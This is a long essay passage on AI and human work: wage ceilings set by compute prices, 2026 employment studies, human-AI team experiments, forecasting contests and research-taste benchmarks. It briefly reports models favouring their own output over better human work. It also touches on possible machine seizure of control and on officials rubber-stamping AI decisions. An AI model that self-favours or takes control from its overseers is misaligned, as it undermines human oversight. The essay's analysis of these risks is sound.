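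No known AI discovery meets all these conditions. The Riemann proof came closest on the day it appeared, and people have made rapid progress with it since. But only two weeks have passed, and the theta tower may have parts that nobody can simplify.

Mathematics is also where people are most likely to notice what they don't understand, because they know for certain the result is right. Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. If a machine chose drugs using a closed idea, doctors would see only that its choices worked more often than theirs. They couldn't easily tell whether it was using an idea they could never grasp, a table too long to read, or an explanation nobody had yet extracted.

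People could also fall behind AI's discoveries even if they were able to understand every one. In October OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, according to Understanding AI. A mathematician who spent a month studying each would need almost 59 years. Thousands of mathematicians could share the work and finish quite quickly, but they would still fall behind if such releases came faster than they could read them. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it well. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his view that a result needs "its right proof rather than its first proof".

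## Would any paid work be left for people?

Employers care about the cost and quality of work, not whether a machine reached its result by a new kind of thought. A mathematician may therefore lose her job even if she understands everything the machines find, or keep it even if she can't keep up with them.

Theoretical physics shows that machines can undercut people without thinking differently from them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems from current research. Most require applying a known technique to a new case, as supervisors often ask new graduate students to do. In one, the agent has to calculate the size of the patterns that form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, and the whole test cost $116.28, or about $2.33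 a problem. Several more of its answers seemed wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Many economists would still expect people to find work, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else does, even if they are worse at making everything.

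Suppose a machine can write 10 short programs or translate 20 pages in an hour, while Tom can write one program or translate 10 pages. The machine beats him at both, but by less at translation. Each page it translates costs it half a program, whereas each page Tom translates costs him only a tenth of one. If both work eight hours and split their time equally, they produce 44 programs and 120 pages between them. If Tom only translates and the machine spends six hours on programs and two on pages, they produce 60 programs and the same 120 pages. They can then trade so that both sides gain:

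| | Programs | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, working alone | 4 | 40 |
| Machine, working alone | 40 | 80 |
| Tom, after selling 40 pages for 12 programs | 12 | 40 |
| Machine's owner, after the same trade | 48 | 80 |

Tom gains from trading with a machine that is better than him at everything, but he may not earn enough to live on. The owner won't pay him more than half a program for a page, because the machine can translate a page in the time it takes to write half a program. If the machine rents for $100 an hour, a page costs $5 and Tom can earn up to $50 an hour. If the rent falls to $2, a page costs 10 cents and Tom can earn at most $1 an hour. His comparative advantage hasn't changed, and an hour's work still buys him up to five programs, but it won't buy him lunch unless food prices have fallen as fast as program prices.

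Matthew Barnett makes the same point in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He argues that anyone can find a job if they accept a low enough wage, so comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages high enough to buy food.

### A ceiling on wages

Tom's case gives a general rule. Let r be the price of a unit of computing, and let k<sub>i</sub> be the number of units a machine needs to do an hour of a person's work at task i. An employer can buy that work from a machine for r × k<sub>i</sub>, so no employer will pay a person more for it. The person can pick whichever task machines find most expensive, so:

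wage ≤ r × the largest k<sub>i</sub>

For Tom, a unit is an hour of the machine's time. An hour of his translating replaces half a unit and an hour of his programming replaces a tenth, so at $2 a unit he can earn at most $1 an hour, by translating. For physical work, the price of a unit has to include the cost of the robot and its energy.

If a physics problem takes an expert eight hours, $2.33 buys eight hours of expert calculation, so the wage ceiling for that task is 29 cents an hour, far below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Physicists earn far more than either amount because they also do things that machines can't yet do well. Chandra and colleagues found that agents tend to propose uninteresting problems and are poor at switching to a simpler question when the original turns out to be too hard. As long as no amount of computing can do a task, its k is infinite and the rule sets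 no limit on the wage.

That protects a physicist's wage but not necessarily the number of physicists employed. If calculation used to take four fifths of the time on each project, one physicist can now run five projects in the time one used to take. A university would have to want five times as many projects to keep all its physicists busy.

Machines could also become cheap competitors without matching the brain's computing power. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) cites estimates that a brain does between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Matching that with chips that do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and rent for $2 an hour would cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour. GPT-6 Astra did a day of expert calculation for a little over $2, the price of seven minutes at the $20 rate.

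### Could scarce computing protect jobs?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026, first published in 2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at all of them, because computing power will always be limited and people don't need any to do their work. In his example, an AI doctor can provide $1,000 worth of care in a one-hour appointment and a human doctor $200 worth. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor sees the patient.

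The example depends on computing being very expensive. If its owners could charge only $500 for the same computing, the patient would get care worth $1,000 and gain $500. The human doctor's care is worth only $200, so a patient who needs one appointment would choose the AI even if the human worked for free. With these figures, the doctor can earn money only if the computing costs more than $800.

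Smith answers that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of what AI produces, so computing always has something valuable to do. This is a good reason to think the price of computing won't fall to zero. But the price has to stay high to protect the doctor, and Smith's argument doesn't show that it will. In Restrepo's model, the economy grows without limit while the price of a unit of computing settles at a fixed level and wages stop growing.

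When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only called this future possible. That future requires some limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, and he now favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

### What the economic models assume

Restrepo assumes that AGI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing food and energy. Other work, such as hospitality and live performance, is supplementary.

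Restrepo explains why machines wouldn't specialise in some bottleneck work and leave the rest to people, as a believer in comparative advantage might expect. If machines produced all the energy and people grew all the food, energy would become plentiful while food stayed scarce, so the owners of the machines would profit by growing food as well. Likewise, the machine in Tom's case spent two hours translating, so its costs set the most he could charge.

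People might keep some supplementary work, but only because their wages for it would be too low to make automation worthwhile. If each brain does 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, the world's eight billion brains together do about 10<sup>28</sup>. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually do 10<sup>54</sup>, in which case wages would be a vanishingly small share of all income. Computers are a long way from that, since he puts today's total at 10<sup>21</sup>, far below the total for the world's brains even on the lowest estimate.

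A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a lot of money, and Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If they weren't, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. Some workers could still lose while others gained more. The argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers needed farmland that data centres had made expensive, they might not be able to afford the move.

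Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look at how wages might change along the way. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over the easier ones first. They then simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | rise along with output |
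| Baseline AGI | every task within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | every task within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages rise at first because only people can do the remaining tasks, and those tasks hold back everything else. Once machines are plentiful enough to end the scarcity of labor, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine. Korinek and Suh's starting figures imply that the wage then falls to a little over a third of its initial level. In the baseline scenario, output then grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat.

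The outcome for wages depends on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh point out that the brain's computing power is finite, which suggests that there is a maximum. If there were always enough harder tasks left for people, wages could rise forever. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could grow very fast if machines automated research and made everything else more productive.

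Even if Deutsch is right that people and AGIs have the same range of thought, wages could still collapse, because the machines in both models do only what people already do.

### Horses, land and energy

Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed. Smith says that feed wasn't the main problem, since calories were getting cheaper. Horses also needed city land for stables and people to look after them, and once there were motor vehicles, that land and labor were worth more in other uses. People likewise need land and energy, and the owners of AI could outbid them for both.

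Barnett argues that AGI would eventually push wages down. He treats each AGI as an extra worker, and he assumes that land is essential and that nobody can make more of it. Suppose land accounts for 10% of the value of output, and the number of workers and the amount of equipment both grow a hundredfold. Output then grows only about 63-fold, so output per worker falls by 37%, and wages fall with it. Better technology could offset this by making everything 58% more productive. Barnett thinks it may well do so for many years, but not forever, because physics limits how productive anything can be. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years.

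In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. An AGI needs only electricity and hardware, so wages could stay at a level that keeps machines running but doesn't feed a person. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

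Smith replies that the supply of chips, rather than energy, may limit computing. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so chips could stay scarce even if energy were cheap. But newer factories make much more powerful chips, and the price of a calculation has fallen for decades even as factories have become more expensive.

A better reply is that horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. Smith expects governments to tax AI or ration its energy before they let people starve, which assumes that people keep their political power. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) add that people have income from other sources, such as investments, and they expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse. Someone who owns shares in the machines could live well without a job, but people who own nothing would depend on the state or on the generosity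 of others, so the horse comparison fits them better.

### Work that machines could do but might not get

The wage ceiling applies only if employers are free to use the machine and customers are happy with what it provides.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues also cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

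Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If that gap lasts, people will keep the open-ended work. The other obstacles are less likely to last, since Kapoor and colleagues want to remove many of them, for instance by making drug trials faster. Staff at an organisation that is slow to change may keep their jobs for ten more years, but a new competitor with no staff could take its customers in the meantime.

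The law can also keep a job for people. If only a licensed doctor may sign a prescription, a machine can't take over that task, however much computing power it has. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic", and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after machines became able to do everything.

Some of these rules have a practical purpose, because a court can punish a careless doctor. But it can also fine the company that supplied a faulty program, so someone can be held responsible without a person checking every decision. A rule that requires a signature may not preserve many jobs, because a lawyer who only has to sign contracts could get through hundreds in a day.

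Some customers want a person to do the work. People still watch Magnus Carlsen play chess, although a program on a laptop could beat him. Restrepo doubts that this preference extends to most services. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if a machine did everything the best therapists do, knew you perfectly and never got tired. He also asks whether anyone would keep sick children away from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

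I think he is right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. He is less convincing about wedding singers and football teams. If customers want a person to perform, a machine can't supply that, so his assumption that computing can replace all work fails.

The amount of paid work left for people would depend on how much people choose to spend on services that only humans can provide. Suppose machines raise output to $900,000 a year for every person, and people spend 5% of that on such services. That would be enough to pay everyone $45,000 a year. If they spent 0.1%, it would be only $900. Nobody knows which share is closer to what people would spend, because they have never had to choose between human services and machines that are better at everything. Even if the total were large, most of it could go to a few stars, as happens in music and sport.

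### Jobs and pay in 2026

So far AI seems to have made it harder for some young people to start a career, without much affecting employment as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company, and updated their figures in August 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% in the jobs most exposed to AI and grown by 10% in the others, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026). That left the exposed jobs 19% behind the others, up from 13% a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and didn't cut their pay. Across all ages, the change in employment hardly differed between exposed and unexposed jobs.

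Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread, and that national surveys show smaller gaps. But the gap remains when they leave out technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

It would make sense for young workers to suffer first. They lost jobs mainly in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down, while experienced workers gained jobs in occupations that rely on practice. RAND's *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026) gives an example from hospital billing, where AI now assigns codes to treatments in the simple cases beginners used to learn on, though hospitals still need experts for the hard ones. Chandra and colleagues have the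 same worry about physics, where some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for students.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, even when it counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The two findings are compatible if young people who can't get jobs exposed to AI are taking other jobs, which would fit the 10% growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in those other jobs.

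The evidence on pay is more contradictory. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in occupations highly exposed to AI after 2023, but no effect on employment. The decline was largest among the lowest earners, and there was no significant effect on top earners.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI removes about 25,000 US jobs a month and adds 9,000 (IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*, 2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month is 192,000 a year, roughly 0.1% of US jobs. Employers blamed AI for 120,136 planned job cuts from January to September, about 21% of all announced cuts (IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'*, 2026). This figure is weaker evidence, because companies may prefer blaming AI to admitting that business is bad. Yale's Budget Lab found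 no clear link between AI and employment in October (EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Even a small effect on the whole economy can be large for the people who lose their jobs. Goldman Sachs found that workers who lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find new ones than other laid-off workers. They were also about ten percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later, and those aged 35 or over had the longest delays (Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026)).

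Near-term forecasts differ widely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a May 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less disruption, with net job losses of less than 2 to 4% over five years. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers over a decade, many of whom would find other jobs. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, total output in 2030 is 32% higher and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% below what they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster.

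Even an accurate forecast of the next few years may be little help in predicting what happens once machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages are still rising a few years before they collapse, so workers who looked only at their pay would have no warning.

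## Does human judgement still add anything?

People who lose their jobs to cheaper machines might still be able to improve the machines' decisions. To find out, researchers have to compare a machine working alone with the same machine working with a person. Chess players began making that comparison in the 1990s.

### Mixed teams in chess

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month before. With a computer on each side, Kasparov's superior calculation no longer gave him much advantage.

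In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which people and computers could enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the computers. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer on its own.

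That stopped being true as the programs improved. Mixed teams still won more games than engines alone at a freestyle tournament in 2014, but an engine playing alone won a similar event in 2017. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use engines, and nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. Grandmasters can learn some of an engine's ideas, but they could help the engine only by finding better moves than it does, and hardly any such moves are left.

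A chess engine sees everything on the board, whereas doctors and managers often know things that a machine doesn't, so they could stay useful for longer than human chess players.

### When a weaker judge can still help

Suppose a machine predicts a shop's weekly sales and is typically wrong by 10 units, while the manager is typically wrong by 20. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average of the two predictions is typically wrong by about 11, which is worse than the machine alone. But weighting the machine's prediction at 80% and the manager's at 20% reduces the typical error to about 9. The manager's prediction improves the result despite being much less accurate, because the two sets of errors partly cancel out.

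They cancel less if the manager and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. If neither is biased, giving the person's prediction some weight helps only when:

correlation between their errors < machine's typical error ÷ person's typical error

In the example, the right-hand side is ½. If the machine improves until it is typically wrong by 5, the right-hand side falls to ¼. Even a manager whose errors were unrelated to the machine's could then reduce the typical error by only 3%, which may not be worth an hour of the manager's time. So people could stop being consulted long before their judgement was strictly obsolete.

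The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can add more than a stronger one who only repeats what the others say. But most people who work with AI read the machine's answer and then accept or overrule it, rather than combining opinions by formula. Suppose a machine gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. A reviewer overrules it ten times, correcting three of its five mistakes but spoiling seven good decisions, which leaves nine mistakes instead of five. The reviewer helps only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the machine, which is harder when the machine is very accurate.

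### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together, which gave 370 comparisons in all. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but it did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. That is a loss of 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

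The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

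*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Goh and colleagues, reports a similar result in medicine. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, and a randomly chosen half could use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

The group's next trial, published in 2025, tested 92 doctors on treating patients rather than diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The doctors used GPT-4 well, but there was no sign that they improved on its answers.

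All of these experiments used models that are now old. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested somewhat newer ones on predicting which new ventures would do best. The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual outcomes. Combining it with the best human expert's ranking lowered the correlation to 0.67, while combining it with another strong model's ranking raised it to 0.77, though that gain could be due to chance.

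Groups of people may have more to offer than one expert. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Abels and Lenaerts with groups of two to sixteen members. Groups that mixed people and language models beat groups of only people or only models. The people were individually less accurate than the models, but their answers varied more. This fits the formula, in which a group benefits when its members' errors differ as well as when they are small. The venture study found no such benefit even when it combined all its evaluators, so variety evidently doesn't help if the added opinions are too inaccurate or get too much weight.

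### Forecasting

People have a better chance at forecasting, because nobody knows the answers when the questions are set. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included how much crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in less than 150 hours, but the people it beat were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

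Metaculus, the website that runs the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average scores per question, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
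|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to rule out luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

A suitable mix of human and bot forecasts would probably have been more accurate than either alone, because the two teams were evidently making different mistakes. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Simply adding more forecasters wouldn't have the same effect, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten.

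The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. However, the institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an obvious interest in the matter, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says its forecasters hardly changed their predictions on a question about the US Federal Reserve, because the Fed had signalled nothing, and they were right. It argues that an AI that follows market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. If the company is right, people are correcting a mistake that AI models share. It recommends combining superforecasters with AI rather than using either alone.

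The forecaster Robert de Neufville has become less confident that people contribute something special. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that machines still have worse judgement than people, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to think. On his account, people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for the proper analysis, which a faster machine can do. For example, a program from Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

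Yann Riviere of the forecasting company Mantic told Hindustan Times that people still have an edge on questions about events years away. Nobody can test this properly yet, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. People may be too expensive even where they help. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

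### Choosing what to try

Scientists also need to judge what is worth doing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. A person or a model described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

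The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The true figure is uncertain because there were so few problems, and the researchers' range is 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

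The experts were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments, so the test doesn't show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 could have done better than the model alone. The transcripts suggest that a person might help by checking whether an improvement is due to chance. The best experts measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. But no submission from either the people or the models contained a component new to the research literature, so the test gives no evidence that people were more original.

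Models did much worse at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used AI to write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. Models then had to predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick it in 77%.

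The researchers' agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% once they had talked in pairs, revised their scores and left out preferences they weren't confident about. Requiring a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale brought it to 77%. Some of the early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

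A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong objected that the people could discuss and revise their answers while the models couldn't. The reply was that giving models more time to reason is fairer. Fable 5's score did rise with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. But discussion can bring in an idea that one reasoner would have missed. According to the forecasting survey, discussion makes groups of different models more accurate, but not groups of copies of the same model.

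TASTE shows that models don't yet share researchers' taste, but it can't show whose taste is better, because it scores a choice by whether experts agree with it. A model that was better than the experts at picking out the most valuable proposals would lose marks each time it disagreed with them. A model can beat the experts on TasteVal, which scores an experiment by what happens when somebody runs it.

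In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and on every task all six fell short of the standard it expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the main findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to judge without human help.

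### Why checkable tasks came first

These results look less contradictory if you consider how soon an answer can be judged. Lean checks a proof in minutes or hours. An experiment in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes to score. A forecast for the Metaculus Cup can take up to four months to resolve, and the value of a research proposal may be unclear for years.

Training is easier when answers can be checked quickly, because developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and strengthen whatever led to the right answers. For open-ended work they need people's ratings, which are slow to collect, and TASTE shows how little those ratings may agree. Forecasting companies avoid waiting for events to happen by giving a program only the information available on some past date and asking it about events whose outcome they already know. They can repeat this as often as they like. People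 can't practise in the same way because they can't forget the news.

A check also helps after training. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in five. If it makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct one, it succeeds 89% of the time. If it has to pick an attempt at random, it still succeeds only 20% of the time. So a model with mediocre ideas can do very well if it has a reliable check, but without one it needs good judgement.

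How easily work can be checked doesn't fully explain which tasks AI agents can do alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 79% of its researchers' tasks in monitoring training runs without help, but only 25% of those in writing the code that runs finished models for users, although programmers can test such code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents completed 69% of communication tasks, which are much harder to check. Some communication tasks may be easy, or the people who assess them may be lenient. Tests can also miss important qualities of a large, messy program, such as whether other programmers can maintain it.

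### A difference in kind, or a lag?

If machines were bad at open-ended work because they lacked a kind of human judgement, more training and computing would not narrow the gap. TasteVal offers a small test of this. For four of its problems, the researchers hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. The models had to work out for themselves what would count as progress, as scientists usually do.

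| Model | Efficiency with scoring shown | With scoring hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

An efficiency of 1 would match the best experts, who always saw the scoring. Each model lost half of its efficiency or a little more when the scoring was hidden. But the newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one with the scoring shown and about nine times with it hidden, so progress was just as fast on the messier version. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so losing half of it sets a model back by about three months. This looks like a lag, though with only four problems, the losses could still be due to chance.

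OpenAI's figures also point to a lag. From March to October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is much slower than popular forecasts based on benchmarks. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark them. That is a good reason to expect the lag to last longer than the forecasts imply, though the agents are still improving. OpenAI says that people remain central to its research.

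TASTE is the best evidence that human judgement still adds something. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on it, although they were among the strongest models at other work. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the scores show no sign of the steady improvement seen in forecasting.

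This could mean that models aren't learning research judgement, or that they are developing preferences of their own. To find out, somebody would have to carry out both proposals in many pairs and compare the results. Even then, researchers might disagree about which result mattered more. Before discussion, people agreed with each other 53% of the time, which makes it hard to believe that they have a special faculty for this that machines lack. Rereading and arguing improved their agreement, and nothing obvious stops machines from learning to do both.

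AI's remaining weaknesses are becoming harder to identify. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI at work people do on a computer, and says the model's gaps are no longer mainly simple errors. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Users don't need to be cleverer than the model to help with this, because they already know what they want.

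### Being right and having the right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), warns against concluding that people who know best should therefore be in charge. He imagines someone answering an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A person could give the same answer to a machine with better judgement than theirs.

Knowing more about a patient's chances doesn't entitle doctors to treat her against her will. An adult may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, even if her doctors correctly predict that she will die without it. Her consent also determines whether an operation is treatment or assault. A machine with perfect medical judgement would also need her consent.

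People who think humans must stay in charge extend this argument to goals. A machine might predict exactly how a new road would affect traffic, noise and house prices, but the residents would still have to decide how much quiet a shorter journey is worth. Deutsch, who counts choosing one's own problems as part of being a person, would presumably agree, though he would give an AGI the same right. Whoever decides should also answer for the result. Residents can question a mayor about the road and vote her out, but a program loses nothing if it is wrong.

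One objection is that letting people choose for themselves doesn't make decisions better. Suppose a program could predict which of two treatments a patient would later be glad to have had, and was right 90% of the time, while patients themselves were right 75% of the time. If patients chose instead of the program, fifteen more in every hundred would get the treatment they liked less. Relying on their own judgement would preserve their right to choose but give worse results by their own standards.

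Joseph Raz's theory of authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), strengthens the objection. Raz argues that an authority is normally justified if people are more likely to do what they have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgement. An accurate enough machine seems to pass that test. But Raz also requires that the matter not be one where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Hardly anyone needs to choose their own dose of an antibiotic, but most people would want to choose whom to marry, even if a program had a better record at it.

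So the objection holds for a great many decisions but not for all. It also doesn't account for decisions in which the right choice depends partly on the person's own answer. If a patient with throat cancer would rather keep her voice than live two years longer, her doctors need to know that, so asking her improves the decision. A machine that knew her well might eventually predict her answer. Asking her would then add no information, and the remaining reason to ask would be that the decision is about her own body.

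This argument supports a continuing role for patients more than for doctors. The patient has a say because the treatment happens to her, whereas people consult a doctor because the doctor knows more. If a doctor's opinion no longer improves the machine's, the patient's right to refuse treatment is not a reason to consult the doctor. The same is true of the engineer who advises the residents about their road, so experts' judgement could become obsolete even if the people they used to advise kept the right to decide.

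People with the right to approve or overrule a machine's decisions might still find that right hard to use. An official who has to approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If she can't follow the machine's reasons in that time, she can either accept everything, which leaves the decisions to the machine, or overrule it on a hunch and usually be wrong. She would do better to set the aims and limits in advance and examine a few decisions closely, but she would need to understand the machine's work well enough to choose which ones.

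## Does the danger depend on whether machines think differently?

People who fear AGI think that humanity could lose control, either because machines seize it or because people gradually give it up, as an official does when she approves a machine's decisions without understanding them. It might seem reassuring if a person could think anything that an AGI could.

Deutsch wrote in his 2019 essay that AGIs could be "very dangerous—exactly as humans are". He expects some of them to become criminals or enemies of civilisation, as some people do. But he thinks members of an open society have no inherent tendency to violence, so he would give AGIs full "human" rights and bring them up in the same culture as everyone else.

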